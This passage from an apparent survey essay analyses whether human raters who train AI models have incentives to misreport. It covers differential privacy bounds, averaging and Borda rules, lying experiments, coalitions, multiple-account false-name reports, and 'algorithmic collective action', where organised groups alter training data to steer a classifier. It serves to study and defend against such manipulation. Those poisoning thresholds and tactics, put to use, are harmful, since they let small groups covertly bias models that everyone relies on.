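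A market designer can use the test to tell good rules from bad ones, but it can't do this for training rules unless raters also receive something that depends on their own answers, such as a bonus.

The guarantee weakens further when each rater makes many judgements. A rater who makes m two-way judgements can submit 2ᵐ different sets of answers. With 100 judgements that is about 10³⁰, far more than the number of raters who will ever exist, so hardly any two reports match and random variation in the counts no longer masks any one rater's report. The theorem still holds in the limit, but no real pool of raters is close to large enough. At realistic sizes, protection has to come from a training method that responds only slightly to each judgement, such as the regularised reward models whose sensitivity falls as β/n.

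### Differential privacy as a guarantee

*Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) instead starts from rules on which no single report can have much effect, whatever the others report. A rule is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's report never changes the probability of any set of outcomes by more than a factor of exp(ε). Here ε measures privacy, and it therefore also limits how much a person can gain by misreporting.

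Let outcomes be worth between 0 and 1 to a rater. If no outcome can become likelier by more than a factor of exp(ε), the average value of the result can't rise by more than that factor either:

value after a lie ≤ exp(ε) × value after the truth.

Subtracting the value after the truth from both sides gives the bound that Avigad (2008) states in lecture slides on the paper:

gain from misreporting ≤ exp(ε) − 1.

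With ε at 0.01, the gain is at most about 1% of the gap between the worst and best outcomes. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) uses the simpler limit 2ε, which is valid for ε up to 1. The bound requires no assumption about how the other reports were produced, and it holds even if the rater has seen all of them.

The exponential mechanism is the standard way to build such a rule. It picks an outcome at random, strongly favouring those with high scores. In the version in Avigad's slides, an outcome's probability is proportional to a starting weight times exp(constant × score). The ideal model trained with a KL penalty has this form, with the starting model supplying the weights, the reward as the score and β as the constant. The earlier limit of exp(2βΔ) on one rater's effect is therefore a case of McSherry and Talwar's result. This limit protects against a rater who judges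 the model by the average quality of its answers.

Randomness can lead developers to choose a less popular model, but a formula in Pai and Roth's survey bounds the likely shortfall in support. Suppose developers choose among ten candidate models, score each by the number of raters who favour it, and set the privacy parameter ε to 0.01. With 95% probability, the chosen model has at most about 1,060 fewer supporters than the most popular one. That is more than a tenth of a pool of 10,000 raters but only about a thousandth of a pool of a million, so this kind of privacy sacrifices proportionally little support in large pools.

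The guarantee weakens gradually with repeated training, because the values of ε add up. If a rater contributes to six weekly batches and each round of training has an ε of 0.01, the total is 0.06 and the gain from misreporting is at most 6.2%. Pai and Roth point out that strategyproof rules in general lack this assurance, because two of them combined may no longer be strategyproof.

The guarantee also weakens for groups. If k raters change their reports together, the factor becomes exp(kε), and the average gain per member is at most exp(kε) − 1. With ε at 0.01, this bound is 10.5% of the scale for ten raters and 65% for fifty. At seventy it exceeds the whole scale, so it no longer limits the gain. According to Avigad's slides, payments within the group don't affect the bound, because the factor applies to the members' total value. If ε falls as 1/n, adding raters strengthens the guarantee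 against one person but not against a group that makes up a fixed percentage of the pool, such as 1%, because kε stays the same.

Pai and Roth mention another drawback. If no report changes the result much, then every report, truthful or not, is close to the best one. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz address this in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design* by combining two rules. Most of the time they use the exponential mechanism, under which people gain little by lying. With a small probability they use a different rule, designed only to encourage honest reports, regardless of how good the result is for the group.

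### Conditions that rater pools may not meet

The definition of strategyproofness in the large treats the other reports as independent draws. If raters have a shared but uncertain leaning, one rater's chance of deciding a vote still falls as the pool grows. Rigid agreement within groups can keep that chance high. Suppose two firms each supply 5,000 raters, and the firms' instructions lead their staff to opposite answers on some question. The vote always splits 5,000 to 5,000, so one additional rater always decides it, even if both firms double their staff. Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits the effect of any one report, whatever the other raters report.

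Both approaches need a cap on the weight of each report. If one rater supplies a tenth of the data in every pool, their influence never falls below a tenth. When a privacy guarantee covers a single judgement, its bound on influence must be multiplied by the number of judgements a rater gives, so a rater's influence does not shrink if their workload grows with the dataset.

The theorems also assume that the set of options stays fixed as the number of participants rises. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, keep the same set of goods as they add people. But an AI model can produce an enormous number of answers, and developers tend to ask about more topics when they hire more raters. Under the exponential mechanism, a longer list of options reduces accuracy, though only in proportion to the logarithm of its length. A reward model may have to fit more features to cover more topics, which would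 offset some of the protection that extra judgements provide.

Finally, n has to be the number of people who judge the same question. A pool of 10,000 raters in which three people judge each prompt may behave like a pool of three. If the developers keep the majority's choice and the other two raters answer by coin flip, each rater decides the result half the time. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022) found a similar condition in advertising markets in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*. An organiser may require, for example, that a certain set of buyers receive a minimum amount of some item. The incentive to lie still vanishes if that set grows along with the market.

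### When many small lies add up

Even where all these conditions hold, the guarantees limit what each person can gain by lying, and Nguyen and colleagues object that this doesn't protect the outcome. Everyone may still have some reason to lie, and a rule's results may go badly wrong if even a small fraction of people do.

The objection is especially strong for a shared model, because everybody's misreports affect the same result. Suppose 10,000 raters score an answer from 0 to 10, and the mean score decides the result. If 1,000 of them truly rate it 3 and the rest rate it 6, the honest mean is 5.7. Each of the 1,000 can lower the mean by only 0.0003 by reporting 0, but if they all do so, even without any contact between them, the mean falls to 5.4.

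A stricter bound on what each person can gain by misreporting still leaves raters a reason to exaggerate. Nguyen and colleagues discuss Liu and Pycia's condition of asymptotic strategyproofness, which requires the gain to vanish for every combination of the others' reports, not just on average. Uniform-price auctions fail it. Suppose 1,000 items are for sale, the highest losing bid sets the price, and rivals submit 999 bids of 100 and the rest at 10. A buyer who wants two items and values each at 100 makes no profit by bidding 100 for both, because the price is then 100. Bidding for only one lowers the price to 10 and leaves a profit of 90. Such cases can occur in a market of any size, but they are rare when bids are random. The mean of ratings meets the stricter condition, because one rater among n can never move it by more than 10/n. But almost every rater whose opinion differs from the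 average can still gain a little by exaggerating.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose uniform strategyproofness. It requires that, as the number of participants grows, the probability that honesty is the best strategy for all of them at once, whatever the others report, approaches 100%. To achieve this, their rule counts how many people submitted each possible ranking and rounds the counts to a nearby point on a coarse, randomly positioned grid. It then calculates prices from the rounded counts, so no single person can change the prices unless a count lies right beside a grid line.

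For example, suppose 100,000 raters rank three models, which can be done in six ways, and the developers round each of the six counts down to a grid with steps of 1,000. A misreport moves one rater from one count to another. It changes a rounded count only if the original count is on a grid line or one below it, which has a probability of 2 in 1,000. The probability that this is true of any of the six counts is at most 1.2%, so there is at least a 98.8% chance that no rater can change the result by lying. However, the rounding ignores up to 999 raters in each count, or about 1% of the pool. A coarser grid would make it less likely that a rater could change the result by lying, but it would reflect raters' opinions less accurately.

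Rounding would do less to encourage honesty in training than it does in a market. Once the grid has fixed the prices in a market, each person still receives the bundle that best suits their own report, so an honest report brings a visible benefit. In training, a rater whose report can't change the rounded counts has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. In the remaining 1.2% of cases a lie may still work, which could tempt a rater who loses nothing by trying.

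## Why a tiny gain does not by itself make raters honest

Under a rule such as the mean, most raters can still gain a little by lying, no matter how large the pool is. As the pool grows, this gain shrinks, but the lie that produces it can get larger.

Suppose a rater thinks an answer deserves 5 out of 10, the other raters' scores average 4, and the developers use the mean. With one other rater, the best report is 6, which brings the mean to exactly 5. With three others it is 8, and with five it is 10. With more than five, even a 10 leaves the mean below 5, so the best report stays at 10.

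| Raters (n) | Best report | Mean if the rater is honest | Mean after the best report | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.25 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 10 | 4.17 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.01 | 4.06 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 4.0001 | 4.0006 | 0.0005 |

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, give the general rule. If a rater can bring the mean exactly to their ideal, their best report is the one that does so. Otherwise, it is the end of the scale that pulls the mean towards their ideal. In a large pool, one report can almost never bring the mean to the ideal, so the best lie is nearly always to report one end of the scale. To choose the end, the rater only needs to know whether the mean will be above or below their ideal.

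### Training as a lottery among raters

Raters who compare answers in pairs have a similar reason to exaggerate. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe each answer by a list of features, such as its length or bluntness. They assume that an answer's value to rater i is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θᵢ. In a comparison z between two answers, let a(z) be the first answer's features minus the second's. The weighted sum of these differences, a(z)·θᵢ, is how much more rater i values the first answer. An honest rater picks the first answer with the Bradley–Terry probability σ(a(z)·θᵢ), where σ(x) = exp(x)/(1 + exp(x)).

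The trained model has weights θ of its own and picks the first answer with probability σ(a(z)·θ). Its impact vector is

ψ(θ) = average over z of a(z) × (σ(a(z)·θ) − 1/2).

Each entry of the impact vector ψ(θ) measures how far the model's choices lean towards one feature, compared with choosing by coin flip. Multiplying the entries by rater i's weights and adding them up gives θᵢ·ψ(θ), the rater's average benefit from the model over coin flips. Two models with the same impact vector are therefore equally good for every rater.

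Standard RLHF pools all the raters' comparisons. Let μ(z) be the share of judgements in comparison z that favour the first answer. The best fit then satisfies an equation much like the one behind the Borda scores:

average over z of a(z) × σ(a(z)·θ) = average over z of a(z) × μ(z).

Subtracting half the average of a(z) from both sides turns the left-hand side into the impact vector:

ψ(θ) = average over z of a(z) × (μ(z) − 1/2).

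A simple lottery has the same impact. For each query, it draws one rater at random and gives the answer that rater picks. On average, each rater therefore benefits exactly as much from the trained model as from the lottery, provided that users' queries follow the same distribution as the training comparisons and the model chooses between answers with the fitted probabilities. For two answers that the starting model gives equally often, the second condition means β = 1.

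The lottery makes the incentive to exaggerate easy to see. If n raters have equal weight, each in effect decides 1/n of the queries, and on those queries a rater would like their preferred answer every time. But an honest rater who values A only 1 unit more than B picks A in just 73% of comparisons, so 27% of the rater's own queries go to B. By always picking A, the rater gains 0.27/n. If the difference in value is x, the gain on that comparison is

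x / (1 + exp(x)) × 1/n.

This gain is largest, at about 0.28/n, when x is about 1.3. It falls to 0.03/n when x is 5, because a rater with such a strong preference already picks A almost every time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove the general result for raters with fixed influence shares. A rater who reports their true weights multiplied by any number above 1 does better than an honest rater, and a larger multiple always does better than a smaller one, so no multiple is best. The gain is proportional to the rater's influence share.

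Whether always picking A is a lie depends on why an honest rater sometimes picks B. If those choices are mistakes, a rater who avoids them is just being careful. If the rater wavers because the preference is weak, always picking A overstates that preference and reduces the influence of people who care more.

### When only the direction of a preference counts

The incentive to exaggerate disappears if judgements reveal which answer a rater prefers but not how strongly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof if an honest rater always picks the answer they value more, under the same conditions on queries and probabilities. A rater's total benefit is a sum over comparisons, and each vote affects only one term. An honest vote makes that term as large as possible, so honest votes also maximise the total. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because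 it covers rules that pick a single winner without using chance.

The result is consistent with the earlier example, in which one of four raters helped A by falsely ranking B below C. Suppose that this rater values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and that the trained model faces each pair of answers equally often with β at 1. The lie then gains the rater about 0.10 on choices between A and B but loses 0.15 on choices between B and C and 0.20 on choices between A and C, for a net loss of 0.25. In the earlier example, the model chose among all three answers at once, with β at 5, and hardly ever produced C, so the lie did the rater almost no harm. The theorem covers a model that reproduces its raters' disagreements in the same proportions, and it may not hold when developers optimise harder.

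Even when raters only choose A or B, without a scale from "better" to "much better", their consistency over many similar comparisons partly reveals how strong their preferences are. The theorem describes the limit in which raters never waver, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the difference from this limit shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive. Developers must also fix the raters' weights in advance, because if they drop people who often disagree with the majority, a rater may keep more influence by sometimes pretending to agree.

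### When everyone exaggerates

If all raters exaggerate without limit, pooled RLHF becomes the lottery in which each rater always picks the answer they prefer. This can be harmless when everyone cares equally, because the model just gives the majority's answer more often. Exaggeration does harm by hiding which raters care most.

Suppose 70% of raters value A 0.5 units more than B, while 30% value B 4 units more than A. On average, B is better by 0.85 units. If the raters are honest, the model gives B 56% of the time, because the minority almost always picks B and the majority often picks B too. If everyone exaggerates, the model gives A 70% of the time. The students who needed the Pell Grant in the college-admissions example would lose out in the same way.

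Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much benefit is lost by ignoring the strength of preferences for 2,387 raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of more than 200,000 judgements of language models' answers by people in five countries. They reduced the answers to 15 features, estimated each rater's weights from their choices, and calculated how much each rater would benefit under different rules. The lottery with unwavering raters brought 26.0% less average benefit than the best possible model. In three other datasets, the loss ranged from 15.7% for choices about who should receive a kidney to 41.8% for trolley problems, which ask whom to save when not everyone can survive. The loss was smaller where people agreed more. In theory, the loss can come close to 100% when a few people care intensely and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

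These figures estimate how much is lost by making training strategyproof. They don't show how often raters exaggerate, because the calculations treat everyone's recorded choices as honest. The 26% also doesn't measure the damage from exaggeration alone, since pooled training falls short of the best model even when raters are honest.

When developers use the mean of ratings, raters who exaggerate also react to one another. Suppose 70% of raters want an answer to score 6 and 30% want it to score 3. Honest reports average 5.1. The raters who want 3 have a reason to report 0, which lowers the mean to 4.2. The others then raise their reports until the mean reaches 6, which happens when their reports average about 8.6. They don't all report 10 because that would raise the mean to 7, higher than they want.

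At that point the raters are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing their report. The majority has the outcome it wants, and the minority is already reporting 0, the lowest score. The outcome is 6 whether there are ten raters or ten million, even though each minority rater's gain from reporting 0 instead of 3 is only 3/n. The minority ends up 3 points from its ideal, compared with 2.1 if everyone had been honest. Returning to honesty on its own wouldn't help the minority, because the majority would still bring the mean to 6.

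Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium outcome is always unique. In a large pool of equally weighted raters, this outcome is the score y at which the share of raters who want a score above y equals y/10. If many raters share an ideal, the outcome may be exactly that ideal, as it is here. The table varies the share of raters who want 6, and all the others want 3.

| Share who want 6 | Honest mean | Equilibrium |
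|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 3 |
| 40% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 4.8 | 6 |
| 70% | 5.1 | 6 |

Strategic reporting makes the outcome more sensitive to who is in the pool. As the share rises from 40% to 60%, the mean under honest reporting rises by 0.6 points, while the equilibrium rises by 2.

*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) shows that the equilibrium in a large group differs from the honest mean by at most about 2.1 points on a ten-point scale. The difference is largest when the honest mean is 5. Moderate raters have more room to exaggerate than extreme ones. For instance, if 71% of raters want 7.1 and the rest want 0, the honest mean is about 5. The raters who want 0 can't report anything lower, but the others can report 10, which raises the average to 7.1.

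This calculation assumes that everybody knows what the others want. Renault and Trannoy report finding the same outcome in related work on large groups whose members lack this information.

### What a lie costs the rater

Many people might not bother to lie for a gain of 0.0003 points. Suppose lying has a cost c, measured in the same units as the gain, because it takes effort, feels wrong or might come to light. If the gain is g/n, the rater stays honest when

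g/n < c, which is the same as n > g/c.

For a rater who wants 3 while everyone else reports 6, g is 3 points. If c is worth 0.001 points, this rater will be honest in any pool of more than 3,000 raters.

Raters differ in how much they mind lying, so the result depends on how many of them barely mind it. Suppose raters like this one lie only if they gain more than some threshold, and their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 points. Then 3% of them lie in a pool of 10,000 and 0.3% in a pool of 100,000, and the distortion disappears as the pool grows.

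If misreporting has no downside for a fixed share of raters, the distortion persists however many raters there are. In the pool where 70% want 6 and 30% want 3, the mean rises from 5.1 to about 5.3 if a tenth of each group reports the end of the scale, and to about 5.6 if a quarter does. Once about 47% are willing to do so, the mean reaches 6, the same outcome as when every rater is strategic.

Raters also act on the influence they think they have. A rater who overestimates it a hundredfold will keep lying until the number of raters reaches 100 times g/c.

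If a rater's reluctance to lie is fixed, small gains make honesty plausible, because even slight reluctance outweighs them. But reluctance may shrink along with the gain. In a pool of 10,000, the lie moves the mean by only 0.0003 points, so it barely harms any other person, and it barely hurts the liar if it backfires. Suppose reluctance depends on the harm to each person affected. It is then h/n for some constant h, and the rater is honest when g/n < h/n. The n cancels out, so a rater for whom g exceeds h will lie in a pool of any size.

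A rater might instead add up the effects on everyone. The lie moves the mean 3/n points away from what each of the n − 1 other raters wants, so the total harm stays at about 3 points as the pool grows, while the rater's own gain shrinks. A rater who cares about the total harm therefore has a strong reason to be honest in a large pool.

But adding up small effects across users can also favour lying. Suppose a rater believes that a lower score would make the model better for its 100 million users. A shift of 0.0003 points for each user adds up to 30,000 points. The gain from misreporting depends on the rater's own preferences, so it can be large for a rater committed to a cause, even if their share of influence is tiny.

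### How people behave when they could lie

Experiments on lying for money offer some evidence about how reluctant people are to lie. Typically, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number, and receives more money for reporting a higher one. Researchers can't prove that a particular report is false, but they can compare the group's reports with what honest reporting would produce.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They scored reports on a scale where an honest group would average 0 and a group whose members all claimed the highest payment would average 1. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter,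 and people behaved very similarly.

Most people evidently mind lying, but a quarter of the possible distortion can matter when everyone's reports feed into one result. The average of 0.234 would result if 23% of people lied as much as possible and the rest were honest. If 23% of each group in the 70–30 pool reported their group's end of the scale, the mean would rise from 5.1 to about 5.5. That shift is half the distortion in the full equilibrium, and it would be the same in a pool of any size.

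People lied about as much for small sums as for large ones. The largest possible gain from lying varied 500-fold between experiments, from cents to $50, yet an extra dollar changed the average by no more than 0.005 on the scale. If each person had a fixed aversion to lying, we would expect fewer lies at lower stakes. The finding weakens the argument that raters become honest because their gains are small. It doesn't refute the argument, because a rater's gain in a pool of 10,000 may be worth far less than a cent, and lying could still become rarer at stakes below those in the experiments.

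Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 participants to find out why people tell the truth. In one, the researchers could see the number because a computer drew it, and participants overstated their results significantly less than when the number was private. A fixed dislike of lying can't explain this difference. Only two of the many explanations the researchers tested fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest. Nobody can observe a rater's true preference, so raters are closer to the participants who drew their numbers in private, who lied more.

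Many people also stop short of the biggest lie. In experiments with six possible results, participants reported the second-highest one more often than chance would produce. Raters who behave like this might report a 3 as a 2 instead of a 0, which would distort the mean less than the equilibrium calculation predicts.

According to Renault and Trannoy, the first experiment on manipulating an average vote, by Marchese and Montefiori in 2010, found no strong misrepresentation. The results fell between the predictions for honest voting and for strategic voting.

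Firms' behaviour under a French training tax looks more strategic. Firms had to pay the tax but could choose which schools or programmes received their money, so the overall division was a weighted average of their choices. Firms, especially small ones, typically gave all their money to one institution even though they could split it. The theory predicts this for voters with little influence, although supporting a single school may also just be simpler.

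People often miss chances to gain even when they have a lot of influence. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyses 115 elections in which groups of four people ranked one another to choose a leader. In about 70% of them, at least one person could have done better by voting differently, judging by the preferences participants reported separately. Some of these voters may have preferred to be honest, and others may not have seen the opportunity. A rater who only has to report the end of a scale has an easier task than these voters did.

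People sometimes act strategically even when they have almost no chance of changing the outcome. In national elections, some supporters of small parties vote for a larger party they like less in order to keep out a third, although one ballot almost never decides the result.

None of these experiments involved people rating an AI model's answers. Raters may be more honest than the participants because no money depends on which answer they prefer. They may also be less honest, if they think lying serves a good cause. Developers could test this by giving the same comparisons to two randomly chosen groups of raters and telling only one group that its answers will train a model. A systematic difference between the groups' answers would give a first estimate of how much raters misreport.

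## What coordinated groups of raters can do

One rater who lies has little effect in a large pool, but a coalition of raters who coordinate their reports can combine its members' influence. Adding raters protects a model against a coalition of fixed size, but not against one that makes up a fixed share of the pool. When training ends in a choice between closely matched options, the share a coalition needs to change the outcome falls as the pool grows.

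### Groups and averages

When the outcome follows an average, the effects of a group's members add up. If k of n raters think an answer deserves 3 but report 0, the mean falls by 3k/n. The drop is 0.03 points for 100 raters in a pool of 10,000 and the same for 10,000 raters in a pool of a million.

Lies also add up in the Bradley–Terry reward model. If k of A's supporters falsely rank B below C, as one did in the earlier example, A's lead over B in a large pool of n raters is about 2k/n. A hundred liars among 10,000 raters have the same effect as one liar among 100. With β at 50, either raises A's share of the trained model's answers from about 50% to 73%.

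If developers double their pool by hiring from the same population, they will probably also double the number of raters who support any particular cause. Those raters' share of the pool, k/n, then stays the same, and the larger pool gives no extra protection against them.

### The square-root threshold

When the reports instead decide which of three or more options wins, a coalition succeeds only if the race is close enough for its members to reverse the outcome.

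Suppose 10,000 raters rank the options A, B and C, each of the six rankings is equally likely, and the Borda count picks the winner. Suppose also that A finishes first, B second and C third. Raters whose true order is C, B, A prefer B to A. Each of them can give B one more point, without changing A's total, by falsely ranking B above C. A coalition of these raters can make B win if it has more members than the number of points by which A leads B.

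That lead exists only by chance. It averages about 85 points in a pool of 10,000 and 850 in a pool of a million, because random differences between totals grow in proportion to √n. A normal approximation gives these chances of success:

| Coalition members | Pool of 10,000 | Pool of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 66% | 8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 66% |
| 10,000 | not possible | almost 100% |

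The coalition's critical size is thus around √n, which is 100 raters in a pool of 10,000 and 1,000 in a pool of a million. If a developer uses 100 times as many raters, the coalition needs only ten times as many members, so its critical share of the pool falls from 1% to 0.1%.

Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, proved that this threshold applies to a broad class of voting rules, including nearly all those that researchers study. Under these rules, every vote adds points to several totals, and only the order of the totals matters. If a coalition has about n^p members among n raters and p is below 1/2, its chance of being able to change the result is at most of order n^(p − 1/2). With a million raters and p at 1/4, the coalition has about 32 members and a chance of around 3%, apart from a constant factor. If p is above 1/2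 but the coalition is still a vanishing share of the pool, it can make any of the options win, with a chance of failure that shrinks exponentially in n^(2p − 1).

These results left open what happens when the coalition's size is a fixed multiple of √n. Mossel and colleagues proved that the chance of success then rises smoothly with the multiple. It is above zero even for a small multiple and below 100% even for a large one, so no particular group size separates safe coalitions from dangerous ones.

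The coalition in the Borda example formed after the votes were known, from raters who happened to have the right ranking. An organiser who has to fix the membership before anyone votes can't choose members this way, but Mossel and colleagues prove that the same √n scale applies in both cases.

Simulations give an idea of the odds for such a fixed group. Walsh (2009), in *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?*, studied the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one option and the option with the fewest vetoes wins. There were three options, n voters who voted at random, and k additional voters who worked together for one option. Walsh simulated 10,000 elections for each combination of sizes and found that the results closely followed a simple formula:

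chance that the coalition's option wins = 1 − (2/3) × exp(−k/√n).

Without a coalition, the chance is one in three, as expected. With 10,000 other voters, ten coalition members raise it to 40%, 100 to 75% and 300 to 97%. The votes in these simulations carried random weights, but changing the range of the weights did not visibly change the curve.

Xia later showed that, for the Borda count and many other common rules, the chance that some coalition of up to k voters can change the result is of order k/√n until it levels off. Until then, each additional member adds about as much to that chance as the one before. The same rate applies if the members change their votes against their own preferences, for example because someone is paying them.

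Making a last-place option win is harder. Xia's rate is of order (k/√n)² with three options and (k/√n)³ with four. With three options, ten raters in a pool of 10,000 would have a chance of around 1% instead of 10%, again ignoring constant factors. Each new member adds more to the chance than the previous one, until the coalition's size approaches √n.

### When one option has a clear lead

All these figures assume that raters are split almost evenly between the options. If most raters truly prefer one option, its lead grows in proportion to n, and so does the size of the coalition needed to overturn it.

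For example, suppose the option with the most first-place votes wins. A is the favourite of 45% of raters, B of 35% and C of 20%, and C's supporters all prefer B to A. Each of them can reduce A's lead over B by one vote by falsely naming B as their favourite. In a pool of 10,000, A leads by 1,000 votes, so 1,001 of C's supporters have to do this for B to win. In a pool of a million, 100,001 have to. Both are just over a tenth of all raters. A coalition of 1,000 could decide a close race among a million raters, but it has practically no chance against a lead of 100,000.

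Mossel and colleagues' theorem assumes that every option keeps some minimum chance of winning, so it excludes cases where an option's chance shrinks toward zero as the number of raters grows. In Xia's analysis, which includes these cases, a coalition's chance of success stays exponentially small until the coalition reaches a certain fraction of all raters. That fraction depends on how far ahead the leading option is.

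Rater pools judge many questions, and a coalition may not know which ones are close. If the winning answers' leads are spread evenly between zero and half the pool, a coalition of 1% of the raters, each able to reduce a lead by one vote, can change the outcome on about 2% of the questions. This percentage does not depend on the size of the pool. It is the group version of the 1/n rate for a single rater who does not know how opinion divides.

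The square-root threshold therefore matters most for questions on which raters are evenly divided. Politically controversial topics are plausible examples, and they also give people the most reason to organise.

### Why anyone would join

Even in a powerful coalition, each member may have little reason to take part. In the Borda example, a coalition of 100 among 10,000 raters has a 66% chance of success. If one member stays out, the chance drops by only about half a percentage point, and that person still gets the preferred model if the others succeed. A rater therefore does better by staying out if the burden of joining is greater than about half a percent of the value of winning.

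Economists call this free-riding, and Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) made it central to the study of group behaviour. Free-riding gets worse as the pool of raters grows. In a pool of a million, the coalition needs 1,000 members for the same 66% chance, and each member adds only about a twentieth of a percentage point to that chance. The coalition needs a smaller share of the pool, but it has to persuade more people, each with less reason to join.

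When the outcome is a mean, coordination doesn't change each rater's incentive. With n raters, one who wants 3 moves the mean 3/n closer to it by reporting 0 instead of 3, whether or not 99 others do the same, as long as the mean stays above 3. Raters who ignore such a small gain when acting alone have no selfish reason to act on it as part of a group.

An organiser can overcome this problem. An organiser who cares strongly about the outcome benefits from the whole group's effect, so recruiting 100 people may be worth considerable effort. The organiser can save members effort by telling them exactly what to report, and can appeal to loyalty or a shared cause. A firm that employs raters could do the same through its instructions.

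*Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on music fans who already organise in this way to promote their favourite artists on online platforms. Organisers have to teach people how a platform works and adapt their instructions to different devices, which leaves room for misunderstanding. The paper also cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared resources such as fisheries and found that small groups with similar members cooperate more easily.

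### One person with many accounts

Free-riding disappears when one person controls the whole coalition. Someone who opens 100 accounts gets the full benefit of 100 reports and doesn't need anyone else to cooperate or agree. Researchers use the term "false-name reports" for reports submitted under extra identities. These reports are a greater danger where anyone can open an account, as with ratings from the public, than where an employer knows each rater.

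False-name reports also work against rules that are strategyproof when each person has one account. In a majority vote between two options, a rater can't gain by voting for the one they like less, and a coalition can't gain either, because everyone who prefers A already votes for A. But a rater who prefers A can help it win by casting more votes from extra accounts. If 10,000 people vote by coin flip, the losing option trails by fewer than 100 votes about two-thirds of the time. A person who prefers that option and has 100 extra accounts could then reverse the result.

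The median has the same weakness. In the earlier example, three raters rated an answer 3, 6 and 6, and the first could not lower the median of 6 by reporting 0. If that rater opens two more accounts and reports 3 from each, the ratings become 3, 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the median falls to 3. Every rating matches the real opinion of the person who gave it, but the extra accounts make one person's opinion look like that of three people.

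In the large-number results, n is the number of separate people. A developer who counts accounts instead may believe that each person has a share of 1/n when one of them has 100 times as much by running 100 accounts.

### Groups that never agreed to anything

Raters can also act like a coalition without any contact. When developers use the mean, raters who want a lower score all have the same best lie, so they distort the result just as they would under an agreement, without anyone having to direct or monitor them.

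Free-riding is less of an obstacle here because each of these raters acts for their own small gain, not for the group's success. Their number also tends to rise with n. A developer who looked only for messages between raters or for accounts with a common owner would miss them.

Uncoordinated lying works less well when raters have to rank several options, because lies by supporters of both A and B can lift C, which nobody wants. An organiser can keep C from rising too far by limiting how many members lie, but individuals acting separately can't. The most harmful unplanned groups are therefore likely to form where everyone on one side can see the same simple way to exaggerate.

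### Experiments on collective action

Computer scientists study organised changes to training data, which they call algorithmic collective action. Moritz Hardt and three colleagues started this research in 2023 with *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. In the paper, a company trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, on its users' data. A group making up a share α of the users changes its data so that the classifier learns to connect a recognisable feature with a category the group has chosen. The group's success is the fraction of new inputs with this feature that the classifier puts in that category.

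Karan and colleagues restate the main guarantee. For a classifier that always picks the most frequent category in its data, it is

success ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × u × Δ.

Here u is how common the feature is in everyone else's data. Δ measures how strongly their data favour some other category for inputs with the feature, and is at most 1. Suppose α is 1% and Δ is 1. If the feature occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, the group is guaranteed 99% success, but if it occurs in one of every 100, the guarantee falls to 1%. So a small group does best where other people have supplied almost no data.

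The total number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so a company with ten times as many users gets no extra protection if the group also has ten times as many members.

In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) asked what a group can predict from its own members' data before it acts. They simulated a platform with a million users who rate cars as excellent, good, average or poor. The group wanted the classifier to give poor ratings to a certain type of SUV. Their theory guaranteed a large effect once the group made up about 10% of users, but in the simulation just under 5% was enough. When the group only wanted to stop the classifier from rating these cars excellent, about 3% was enough.

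Gauthier and colleagues compared simulated platforms with 500,000, one million and two million users, and found that a group with the same share of users could guarantee itself more success on the larger platforms. A larger group has more data to estimate how everyone else behaves, so it can plan better. This matters most when the best strategy depends on other people's data. The cars and ratings were synthetic, and the simulation assumed that the group's members resembled other users, which is probably not true of people who campaign against SUVs.

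#### Mistakes within a group

Real groups also make mistakes. Karan and colleagues trained a small language model to predict suitable occupations from 20,000 résumés, and simulated a group trying to make the model link a feature of the text with one occupation. Some members carried out the plan incorrectly. When the group accounted for 0.5% of the data, mistakes in both the text and the occupation reduced success from nearly 100% to below 60%. Mistakes in the text alone did much less damage.

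A group making up 0.25% of the total, in which 10% of members made mistakes, did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger group had more correct résumés, about 60 compared with 45, so it must have done worse because its mistakes did active harm. The researchers' theory explains this through the ratio of incorrect to correct contributions, which was about 0.11 in the smaller group and 0.67 in the larger one. An organiser may therefore gain more by giving members clear instructions than by recruiting more of them.

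#### Several groups at once

Groups may also interfere with one another. Karan and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which two groups tied the same feature to different categories, and both became much less successful. In one case, two groups failed even though they used different features, perhaps because the classifier treated the features as similar.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derive guarantees for any number of groups. A group's success depends on its own size and on how strongly each other group's data support or oppose its aim, weighted by that group's size. Groups with compatible aims can therefore strengthen one another without merging. Battiloro and colleagues checked the guarantees on synthetic data and US census data.

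#### Training with added privacy

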